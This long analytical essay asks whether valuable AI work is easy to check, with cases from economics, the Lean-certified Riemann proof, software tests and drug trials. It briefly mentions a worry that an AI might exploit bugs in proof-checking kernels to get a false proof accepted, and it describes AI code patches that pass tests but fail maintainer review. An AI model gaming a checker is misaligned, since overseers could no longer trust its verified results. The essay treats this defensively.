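Wage data are inconclusive so far. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) compares 22 broad groups of US occupations. From 2019 to 2023, wage growth was 6.5 percentage points lower for each additional unit on an index of exposure to AI. But it was already 3.9 points lower per unit from 2015 to 2019, before ChatGPT existed. The difference of 2.7 points is not statistically significant.

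Exposure is also a poor stand-in for verifiability, because it measures how far AI's abilities overlap with a job, not how easily anyone can check the work. The model makes predictions about tasks, but an occupation usually mixes tasks that are easy and hard to check, and *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that occupation-level data cannot test predictions about tasks. Even if the price of a task falls, the pay of people who used to do it may not. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), automation can raise wages when it takes over the parts of a job that need less expertise, and lower them when it allows more people to do expert work.

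In *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (Social Europe, 2026), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey calls the time people spend checking AI output a "verification tax". He contrasts a study of customer-support staff, who became about 14% more productive with an AI assistant, with a study of experienced open-source developers, who became about 19% slower with the AI tools of early 2025. His explanation is that standardised support answers are easier to evaluate. But the two studies also differed in their workers and tools, and the second is too old to describe current systems.

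### The decisions that people have left

Selection can make the remaining valuable work harder to check even if prices never change. Suppose a company faces 100 decisions, with 25 in each combination of high or low value and easy or hard to check, so value and difficulty of checking are uncorrelated. The company then delegates all 25 of the high-value, easy-to-check decisions and 10 of the low-value, easy-to-check ones.

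| Kind of decision | At the start | Delegated | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| High value, easy to check | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| High value, hard to check | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Low value, easy to check | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| Low value, hard to check | 25 | 0 | 25 |

Of the 65 decisions left, all 25 valuable ones are hard to check, compared with 25 of the 40 low-value ones. Coding high value and difficulty as 1 and their opposites as 0 gives a correlation of (25 × 15 − 0 × 25)/√(25 × 40 × 50 × 15), or about 0.43, even though no decision has changed in value or become harder to check.

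The effect can be larger when measured by value. Suppose delegating a high-value decision is worth 10 points and delegating a low-value one is worth 1. At the start, the hard-to-check decisions account for 275 of the 550 points, or half. By delegating its 35 decisions, all of which people can check, the company captures 260 points. The hard-to-check decisions then account for 275 of the remaining 290 points, or 95%.

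Statisticians call this effect Berkson's paradox. Here it depends on the company choosing decisions for both their value and their ease of checking. If the company had ignored value and delegated 18 valuable and 18 low-value easy decisions, 7 of each would remain and the correlation would still be zero. The pattern also ends once the company delegates the last 15 easy decisions, because everything left is then hard to check and only half of it is valuable.

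Real work seems to come in all four combinations. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) sorts tasks by how novel they are and how easily software can check them. Routine bug fixes are easy to check, but so is a new algorithm that comes with tests. Product strategy is novel and hard to check, while standard reports are routine and still need a person to review them. These examples make it plausible that value and difficulty of checking vary separately, although novelty isn't the same as value and the examples don't show how common each combination is.

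There is less evidence about what people delegated first. Catalini and colleagues say that the first widely adopted AI systems produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which people could check in seconds. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, repeats the point, but neither source compares the value of those tasks with that of the tasks people kept for themselves. Software is probably the clearest case, because it has unusually fast feedback and many automated tests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a report that AI agents at Stripe, a payments company, produce more than 1,300 proposed code changes a week.

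This selection probably began long before AI. Spreadsheets took over much of the arithmetic, which is valuable and easy to check, so today's managers may already be choosing from the work that earlier machines left them. A survey of only the decisions managers still make couldn't show whether the valuable ones are harder to check because of this selection or because of a natural link between value and difficulty of checking, such as the information gap. To separate the two, the survey would also have to cover the work that machines already do, and measure the value of delegating that work rather than its price.

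## The case that great value is already checkable in mathematics and software

Some very valuable work is hard to do but easy to check, and AI has improved fastest at this kind of work. People who hold this view point mainly to mathematics, where AI has settled famous open problems and computers have confirmed the proofs, and to software, where AI can complete projects that would take a person months. If they are right, people in these fields can delegate work that is both valuable and easy to check.

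### The verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei explained why AI improves fastest at checkable tasks. Many tasks, such as filling in a sudoku, take much longer to do than to check. Others, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as long to check as to do. A few are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Wei's "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He adds that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

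Wei gives five conditions that make a task suitable for training. One of his examples, finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1, meets all five, while the diet example meets few.

| Condition | Packing hexagons | Judging the diet |
|---|---|---|
| People agree on what a good answer is | Yes, a smaller outer hexagon is better | Partly, since people may weigh health effects differently |
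| Checking an answer takes seconds | Yes | No, it takes years |
| Developers can check many answers at once | Yes | Only by recruiting many groups of volunteers |
| The score closely tracks quality | Yes | No, because volunteers cheat and their health varies for other reasons |
| The score ranks answers instead of just passing or failing them | Yes | Yes, but roughly |

The conditions matter because of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that Christiano described. The training software scores the attempts, then adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a check takes one second and a developer can run 1,000 at once, a day of training yields about 86 million scores. If each check were a one-year diet trial, running 1,000 at once would yield 1,000 scores a year. Ranking matters most on hard problems, because when every attempt fails, a pass-or-fail test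 gives them all the same score and the system can't learn which came closest.

Scoring errors do less damage when they are random. A grader that randomly gives the wrong verdict 40% of the time still passes 60% of good answers and only 40% of bad ones, so a system can learn from it with enough attempts. A grader that always scores longer answers higher is worse, because more training just teaches the system to write longer answers.

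Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument later in 2025. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he asks how far an AI can "practice" a task, which requires restarting it, making many attempts and getting a score for each.

Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that most of these are easy to verify. But he also notes that a hard-to-grade benchmark would struggle to become popular. His evidence therefore supports the claim that AI masters checkable tasks, but doesn't show much about how AI does on other tasks. METR has since tried two that are less checkable, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people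 at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results are what the law predicts, though two tasks are weak evidence.

The law strengthens the objection that Christiano's forecast raised against the information-gap argument. If AI's lead over people is largest on checkable tasks, those tasks tend to be more valuable to delegate.

But the law has no bearing on how much a task matters. Packing 11 hexagons, for example, is useful to few people. The argument for great value in checkable work depends on finding important problems that also meet Wei's conditions, and solving one can be enough. Wei's example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes many candidate solutions to a problem, scores them and tries to improve on the best. Someone who wants the answer to a single valuable open problem has no reason to care whether the system does well on problems it didn't train on, though researchers usually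 worry about this.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that all zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line, apart from some that mathematicians already understand. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that this would give the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. Mathematicians have also proved many other theorems by assuming the hypothesis is true.

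On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. He posted no paper, only a four-page note and 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Reading the code at one line per second without a break would take more than six months. But the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

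They could do this because Lean separates writing a proof from checking it. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this checking. It applies the same checks whether a careful mathematician or an unreliable AI wrote the proof, so people don't have to trust the author. In Wentworth's argument with Christiano, the worry was an author who searches for a program that seems clear but isn't. An invalid proof that seems clear would still fail the kernel's checks, so a dishonest author would have to find a bug in the kernel to get it accepted.

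The communities made four checks. First, they checked that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already written one for Mathlib, Lean's main library of definitions and theorems, so neither Alpöge nor Claude chose it. Second, dozens of people compiled the code (turned it into a form a computer can run) and got the same result. Third, two separate tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code was exactly Mathlib's version of the hypothesis. Fourth, several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

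Using several checkers guards against bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found a number of bugs in Lean's kernel and similar programs. Some people began to worry that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner hasn't seen an AI do this without being asked to, but wrote a new checker that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities used this checker and another of the same kind on the Riemann proof.

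Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, checked the proof separately. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that a second kernel checked nearly 1.5 million definitions and intermediate results and found no errors. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the original. Rubinstein's checks also confirmed the shorter version.

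Until recently, few proofs were checkable in this way, because translating a proof into formal language took so much work. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour. In September 2026, Anthropic's AI formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Both theorems already had ordinary proofs, so these figures measure only the time taken to make a proof checkable. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, writes that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can now verify their own papers. Mathematics has become much more verifiable within about a year, although the subject hasn't changed.

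### What people still have to judge

Lean can certify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about the language, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3. The post gives a short formal version that looks right but omits the requirement that the numbers be positive. This version is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

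Nobody could prove that version, so people would notice the mistake. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof. If someone wrote "*n* = 4" instead of "*n* is at least 3", Lean would accept an argument that Fermat found in the seventeenth century, even though it covers only that case.

Gaps like this occur in practice. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. According to Xena, for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed so. For one conjecture open since 1960, the code proved a corollary instead.

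Comparing the two statements is usually easy for an expert, but not always. The company Axiom used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what the formal theorem means, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, since a mistake in the list would probably have made the theorem false.

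A certificate also doesn't explain why a theorem is true. Rubinstein is writing a guide to the Riemann proof with the help of three AI systems. The 265-page draft of 22 November reduces the hypothesis to 13 other claims but doesn't fully prove any of them in readable form. Mathematicians knew the hypothesis was true before they had a complete explanation they could read.

### A correct result can be of little practical use

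On 24 November, OpenAI released AI solutions to two problems about linear programming. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts calls them the big open problems in optimisation. Linear programming means making a total as large or small as possible within fixed limits. A company might use it to find the cheapest way to ship goods from its warehouses to its shops.

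One problem was whether a strongly polynomial algorithm exists, meaning one whose number of arithmetic steps depends only on the number of variables and constraints. Methods such as the ellipsoid algorithm are efficient, but they may need more steps when the numbers in the problem have more digits. OpenAI's AI found a strongly polynomial algorithm.

The other was the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The limits in a linear programming problem define a many-sided shape, and the simplex method looks for the best solution by moving along its edges from corner to corner. Hirsch asked whether *n* − *d* moves are always enough to get between two corners of a shape with *n* sides in *d* dimensions. Three moves are enough for a cube, which has six sides and three dimensions. In 2010, Francisco Santos found a shape that needs about 5% more than *n* − *d* moves. Researchers then asked whether some polynomial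 in *n* and *d*, such as *n*²*d*, would always be enough moves. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls running an online collaboration on this question in 2010. OpenAI's AI proved that no polynomial is enough.

Huiberts believed the disproof without reading it, because it came with a Lean certificate, but considered its practical relevance limited. The smallest shape in the proof reportedly has about 10^(10^19) dimensions. More importantly, the simplex programs that companies use don't just move from corner to corner but also use tricks such as slightly changing the limits. Huiberts and colleagues had already shown that versions with this trick are efficient. Lean could check whether the disproof was correct, but it took an expert who knew how the software works to judge what it meant for people who use linear programming.

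### When correct papers are plentiful

Organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, have changed its rules because of AI. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes tools that make it significantly easier to write papers on important open problems, or even solve them, without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. For the 2027 conference, authors may submit at most five papers, under their own names and in public. Each paper needs a video of an author explaining it. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should cover why the results are interesting, and reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

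The two previous conferences each received about 800 submissions. The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, and STOC's public list shows 1,665.

The rules let reviewers use AI to help check whether a paper is correct, but expect them to evaluate the work themselves. This suggests that the main bottleneck is now the time of people who can tell which results matter, rather than correctness. The evidence is limited because the organisers also wanted to discourage mediocre papers and bad talks, they describe the rules as experiments, and conferences rejected correct but dull papers long before AI.

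Choosing good questions can become more valuable when proofs take less work. Suppose a result is worth 100 points if its question matters and nothing if it doesn't. A group that settles five questions a year gains 100 points by raising the share that matter from 20% to 40%. If AI lets the group settle 500, the same improvement is worth 10,000 points. The advantage of choosing well would shrink if AI could settle every question anyone might ask, but readers would still have to choose among the answers.

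### Software projects worth months of work

Software can rarely be checked with the certainty of a Lean proof, but far more businesses depend on it. In August 2025, METR began a new experiment to measure how much AI speeds up experienced developers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which is one sign of its value to them.

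This made the results unreliable. If half of all developers become 50% faster with AI, the other half gain nothing, and most of the first half refuse to join, the study will find almost no benefit. But the refusals are only indirect evidence of value. Some developers may just find work more pleasant with AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which would have put some people off anyway.

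*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in April 2026, describes two software engineering projects that would take people 3 to 30 years. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher there, spent an hour or two writing instructions, then mostly left the AI to work by itself, with occasional reminders about priorities. He estimates that it completed 3 to 12 months' worth of useful work on the projects.

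One of the resulting programs came close to beating a large commercial-style product in some respects, but it had bugs and lacked some features. The other was mostly worse than the best free alternative. The code in both was poor, although Greenblatt later found methods that he thought would have made most of it acceptable. He judged the work himself and didn't name the projects, so others can't easily check his estimate. The AI models were also from early 2026.

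Greenblatt attributes the success to the AI's ability to check its own work. The AI first writes a set of tests, then keeps revising the program until it passes them. Suppose a project has 100 steps and the AI gets each one right 95% of the time. Without checks, the chance of getting all 100 right is about 0.6%. If tests reveal every mistake and the AI gets up to three tries at each step, the chance rises to about 99%, assuming that a failed try doesn't make the next one more likely to fail.

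Wei's law is about training, but this benefit comes while the AI is working. Greenblatt therefore ranks tasks by who can check them:

1. Software tasks that the AI can check cheaply as it goes, such as building a replacement for an existing program, where it can compare the two.
2. Tasks that developers can easily score during training but that the AI can't easily check for itself, such as questions for which only the developers have the answers.
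3. Tasks that are hard for anyone to check.

He thinks AI's performance drops steeply when it can't check its own work, and that the further drop is much smaller when developers can't easily check the work either.

AI can still do poorly on tasks that are easy to check. Greenblatt also gave the AI an easily checked research task, improving something that experts had already made very efficient. It made only about as much progress as a strong human professional would make in a week. It could measure whether each change helped, but it was bad at finding promising ideas and at deciding how long to spend on them. This is a problem for the verifier's law if the law means that being easy to verify is enough for AI to solve a task, although Wei's prediction was about what AI will eventually solve.

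### What tests miss

Greenblatt's method depends on how well the tests catch mistakes. In the 100-step example, if the tests miss one mistake in five, the chance of a fully correct result drops from 99% to about 35%.

METR's study of AI-written patches gives some idea of how much automated tests miss. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. The patches were for scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three widely used Python projects, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. On average, the share of AI patches that maintainers accepted was 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests, according to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers.

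Because the maintainers had accepted only 68% of the human-written patches, METR counted 68% as a perfect score. A 34% acceptance rate for AI patches, for example, would become 50%. METR also found weaker evidence that AI was improving more slowly by the maintainers' standards than by the tests'.

Tests miss problems because they check only the cases someone thought to include. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 quintillion possible inputs, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need almost 600 years to try them all. Most of the time this doesn't matter, because a program that handles a few typical inputs correctly will usually handle similar ones. But an attacker looks for the unusual input that nobody tested. A login form can work for every customer and still let in someone who types a database command instead of a name.

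Other faults don't affect what a program does today. Suppose an AI fixes a tax calculation by copying a rule into five places. Every test passes, but when the tax rate changes next year, a programmer has to find and update all five. Good design prevents such problems, but its benefits may take years to appear. Wei cites Instagram as something that took engineers years to build but that any layperson can quickly check. A layperson can see whether photos load, but not whether passwords are safe or how much the next feature will cost.

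METR's finding doesn't show that software is hard to check. The maintainers found the faults by reading the patches, so a better check was available, but it took an expert's time. The AI systems in that study also couldn't revise their patches, whereas Greenblatt's system could keep revising as long as its tests found mistakes. But an organisation that delegates decisions about patches based on automated tests alone is relying on the weaker check.

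Some software can be both valuable and checkable. Breitner's proof checker, for example, is a program whose formal proof covers every possible input, which no set of tests could do. But such a proof requires an exact statement of what the program should do, such as "never accept a false proof." Goals like "be easy to use" or "be easy to change later" aren't exact enough.

### How far this answers the claim

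The Riemann proof refutes any version of the claim in which valuable work must be hard to check, and it shows that the information gap doesn't always prevent checking. Nobody could prove the hypothesis for 167 years, but once a proof existed, people could confirm it in a day using ordinary computers and a statement of the hypothesis that experts had already agreed on.

The general claim describes a tendency, so a few striking successes can't refute it, especially when people chose them because they were both valuable and checkable. Ordinary cases count too. Lean can check a formal proof of a trivial fact as reliably as it could check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Since the reliability of the check hardly varies even though the value of theorems varies enormously, value and verifiability are probably close to unrelated within formal mathematics.

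These successes may even support the version of the claim about remaining work. Until November, the Riemann hypothesis was among the valuable, checkable problems that nobody had solved. Mathematicians must now explain the proof and decide what to work on next, and Lean can't check whether they do either well. The hypothesis was also an unusually convenient target because generations of mathematicians had already agreed that it mattered, which isn't true of new questions.

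Software has a similar division between deciding what to build and building it. Greenblatt thought little of the work at AI companies was both easy to check and possible without new ideas, even though most of it involved programming. Experiments there can be very expensive, and choosing and interpreting them takes judgment. He thought AI's judgment was improving more slowly than its other abilities. He expected that great skill at easily checked tasks would, by itself, speed up AI research moderately before something else held it back. But he thought that if AI became vastly better at such tasks, it might make up for poor judgment by running enormous numbers of small, cheap experiments.

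## Experimental science, where checks exist but are slow and costly

Experiments can settle many questions about the natural world, but the results that matter most may take years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. In the meantime, scientists rely on quicker tests as proxies. Running enormous numbers of cheap experiments, as Greenblatt suggested, therefore helps only if they predict the results of the expensive ones. Drug companies have struggled for decades to find cheap experiments that do.

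### What each stage of drug development checks

Suppose a company wants a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. Its scientists think that blocking a certain protein would slow the scarring, and a computer model predicts that a particular molecule will attach to that protein. The scientists can use the prediction to choose which molecule to make and test, but the prediction alone doesn't verify anything.

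The table shows what happens next, using typical figures that Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published in 2010. Costs have risen since then.

| Stage | What it checks | Time | Cost per candidate | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tests | Whether the molecule blocks the protein, first in a test tube and then in cells | 4.5 years | $13.5 million | 51% |
| Animal tests | Whether it seems safe enough to give to people | 1 year | $5 million | 69% |
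| Phase 1 trial | Which doses people tolerate, usually in a few dozen healthy volunteers | 1.5 years | $15 million | 54% |
| Phase 2 trial | Whether it seems to help patients, usually a few hundred at most | 2.5 years | $40 million | 34% |
| Phase 3 trial | Whether it helps more than a placebo or an existing drug, in hundreds or thousands of patients | 2.5 years | $150 million | 70% |
| Regulator's review | Whether the evidence justifies selling it | 1.5 years | $40 million | 91% |

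A drug candidate that passes every stage takes 13.5 years and costs about $264 million. Only about 4% of projects succeed, so a company has to start about 24 for each drug that wins approval. Paul and colleagues put total spending at $873 million per approved drug, about 70% of it on projects that fail. Their estimate doubles to about $1.8 billion if it includes what the company could have earned by investing the money elsewhere while it waited for results.

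Phase 2 has the highest failure rate because it is usually the first real test of whether the drug works in patients. Until then, the company relies on evidence from cells and animals, which is often weak. *Managing risks in drug discovery* reports that when researchers tried to reproduce 53 landmark cancer studies, they confirmed the main findings of only six. According to *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)*, only about a third of highly cited findings in animals carried over to randomised trials in people. For stroke, researchers found no evidence that animal results carried over.

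### Does this molecule bind?

The earliest question, whether a molecule attaches to its target, is much cheaper to answer. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a test in which Claude designed small proteins to bind to 15 targets. Claude worked for a day or two at a time with almost no human help. Two outside laboratories then made the proteins and measured whether they bound, a step that typically takes weeks. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 (about 27%) bound, compared with 10% to 15% in a typical project. Claude succeeded on 14 of the 15 targets.

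A cheap check is useful even when nobody can explain the result. Claude Opus 4.8 designed proteins that bound to TNFα, a protein that triggers inflammation and that several expert groups had failed with. The generally more capable Mythos Preview didn't, and Anthropic doesn't know why, but the laboratories could still tell which designs worked. The check isn't perfect, though. One of the 16 targets Anthropic originally chose clumped together and stuck to things indiscriminately, so its results were inconclusive.

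Chemists also need to know whether they have made the compound they intended, and how pure it is. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 a laboratory's raw measurements of one sample. In 19 minutes, Claude calculated a purity of 96.4%; the laboratory's figure was 96.33%. In a related analysis, Claude first reported that four signals had disappeared after a follow-up test, then checked its work and found that only two had.

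These savings come at the start of a long process. Anthropic notes that tight binding is only the first step towards a drug, and that small proteins of this kind aren't a standard type of medicine.

### Better tests or more tests

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, tried to explain why drug research became less productive while its tools improved. From 1950 to 2010, the number of new drugs approved in the US per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending halved about every nine years. Yet in the 1980s and 1990s alone, the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold. They argue that companies gained speed but lost accuracy, and that accuracy matters more.

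In their model, each candidate has a score *Y* on a test, which could be a laboratory measurement, an animal study or even an expert's gut feeling, and a score *R* on a later, more definitive test. The last of these later tests is often the regulator's decision. Both scores follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them, ρ, is the earlier test's predictive validity. If ρ is 1, the earlier test ranks candidates exactly as the later one would, and if ρ is 0, it gives no information about the later result.

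The company continues with a candidate if *Y* is at least some threshold *yₜ*. The candidate is good if *R* is at least another threshold, *rₜ*. The share of the company's choices that turn out to be good is then

P(*Y* ≥ *yₜ* and *R* ≥ *rₜ*) / P(*Y* ≥ *yₜ*).

Testing more candidates helps because the company can be pickier, taking the best one in 10,000 instead of the best one in 1,000. Suppose that one candidate in 100 is good. The formula gives these shares of good choices:

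| Candidates tested for each one chosen | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14% | 23% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 21% | 35% | 52% |
| 100,000 | 28% | 46% | 67% |

With a correlation of 0.4 and 1,000 tests for each choice, 14% of choices are good. Running ten times as many tests raises this to 21%, but increasing the correlation to 0.5 raises it to 23% with no extra tests. When the correlation is weak, most top scorers do well for reasons that have little to do with patients, and more testing mainly finds more extreme examples of such scorers. Scannell and Bosley found that increasing the correlation by 0.1 helped more than a tenfold increase in testing across much of the range they examined. They suspect that most drug researchers would dismiss a difference of 0.1 as experimental noise.

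In one of their examples, a tenth of all candidates are good, and a candidate must score in the top tenth on every test to go forward. With a single test and a correlation of 0.9, the company tests 14 candidates for each good one it finds. Out of 1,400 candidates, it keeps 140, of which about 100 are good, and rejects about 40 other good ones. Two tests with correlations of 0.7 require 33 candidates for each good one, and three tests with correlations of 0.6 require 70. With four tests and correlations of 0.9, the company needs 22 candidates for each good one, and 9% of its choices are bad. If the correlations are 0.3, it needs about 739, and 52% of its choices are bad.

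Adding a test can make decisions worse if its results closely match those of an earlier test but barely predict the final outcome. Agreement between two tests is weak evidence that either predicts that outcome. A team whose laboratory tests accurately predict results in mice can look successful for years, even if neither the laboratory tests nor the mouse results predict what happens in patients.

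The model shows how much predictive validity would matter, but it doesn't measure the predictive validity of any real test. Nobody can give thousands of drug candidates to people to find out how well a test ranks the drugs. In a follow-up paper, Scannell, Bosley and colleagues say that companies manage predictive validity poorly, partly because it is hard to measure before projects succeed or fail. Drug approval is also only a stand-in for benefit to patients.

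Scannell and Bosley suggest that accuracy declined because tests that predict patients' responses well soon lead to good treatments, and researchers then move on to diseases for which they have only poor tests. This resembles the way delegation leaves people with the decisions that are hard to check. If the hypothesis is right, drug research is an example of the remaining-work version of the claim. But the trend can reverse. Approvals rose from about 2012, and Scannell and Bosley attribute the rise to better tests for certain cancers and rare genetic diseases.

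AI that proposes or screens molecules also moves a company down a column in the table, and how much that helps depends on which column the company is in. According to decodingbio's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, feeding AI data from poor biological models just produces wrong answers faster. An AI that helped scientists build more accurate tests could be worth more than one that designed more molecules.

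### When a surrogate endpoint misleads

Trials in patients can also use proxies, called surrogate endpoints, which are measurements that stand in for the outcome patients care about, such as blood pressure for strokes. A good one saves years. For example, doctors can see within weeks whether an HIV drug has lowered the amount of virus in a patient's blood, and this has proved a reliable guide to whether the patient will stay well.

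The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in the US in the late 1980s, exposed the best-known failure of a surrogate endpoint. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats. The trial compared two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo. It enrolled only patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed, so the treatment had worked in all of them as measured by the surrogate endpoint. Over about ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

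The extra heartbeats did predict death, but suppressing them didn't prevent it, and the drugs could cause more dangerous rhythms. A surrogate endpoint is reliable only if a drug's effect on it captures nearly all of the drug's effect on the outcome. A correlation between the surrogate and the outcome among patients can't establish this. Researchers need to know the surrogate's predictive validity, meaning whether drugs that improve the surrogate more also help patients more. They can test this only after several drugs have completed trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. A surrogate is therefore least trustworthy for the first drug that works in a new way, which may also be the most valuable one.

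### An AI-designed drug in patients

Rentosertib is one of the first AI-designed drugs with results from a placebo-controlled trial in patients. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI both to choose the protein to block and to design the molecule.

An early phase 2 trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. Its main purpose was to check safety, but it also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a deep breath, which normally falls as the disease gets worse. That amount rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest daily dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in the 17 on a placebo.

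The result is encouraging, but the groups were small. The 95% confidence interval for the change in lung capacity ran from a gain of 11 to 186 millilitres on the highest dose, and from a loss of 116 to a gain of 76 on the placebo. Lung capacity is also a surrogate endpoint, though a well-established one, and 12 weeks is a short time in a disease that usually kills over several years. Larger and longer trials can settle whether the drug helps.

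Insilico says it took about 18 months to go from choosing the protein to having a molecule ready for the next stage of testing. In Paul and colleagues' figures, this takes 4.5 years. Saving three years out of 13.5 is useful, but nine years would remain even if AI made the laboratory stage instant.

AI could save more money by choosing candidates that fail less often. If the share of candidates that pass phase 2 rose from 34% to 50%, a company would need to test about three in phase 2 for each approval, instead of nearly five. But one promising drug is little evidence of such an improvement. It would take dozens of completed phase 2 trials to show that AI chooses better than people do.

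### An enzyme system with no known function

Basic research can be even harder to evaluate, because a discovery may be real without anyone knowing its use. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a finding in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria, which the company said Claude made with only high-level direction from its scientists.

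Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, reports that Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins for new systems involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Claude worked for 21.5 hours across 949 sessions, with one agent carrying out each task and another reviewing it, and produced 19 reports for people to read. The finding came from an agent that noticed a repeating pattern while reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme. The pattern resembles part of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

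The announcement involves several claims, and some are much easier to check than others.

| Claim | How to check it | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| The DNA contains the repeats | Read the sequence | Confirmed |
| The virus copies the repeats into RNA | Laboratory tests and existing data on infected bacteria | Confirmed, at up to 8% of one virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection |
| The enzyme is active | Laboratory tests | Not yet shown |
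| The system does something useful for the virus | Further experiments | Function unknown |
| People can use it, for example to edit genes | Possibly many years of research | Unknown |
| Nobody had found it before | Search published work and compare unpublished records | Disputed |

The last of these became a public argument. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same enzymes since 2022 and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had published nothing, but it had shared unpublished information with Claude. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), Mestre worried that Anthropic had used this information to train later models. Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on users' transcripts, that its biology team has no access to them, and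 that it knew of no earlier published work on the system.

Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that in October Mestre called the two discoveries "essentially the same finding". He didn't allege deliberate copying and said he couldn't prove that Anthropic had taken his work. He thought it more likely that the search had relied on more human direction and existing knowledge than Anthropic's description suggested. Anthropic's technical report says the search itself ran without human intervention, but that its authors directed the later analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code.

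A literature search can show only that nobody had published the finding. Dated files could show who noticed the repeats first, but outsiders can't yet compare the two bodies of work. If both groups found the pattern independently, that is some evidence that it deserves attention, though it doesn't show what the system does.

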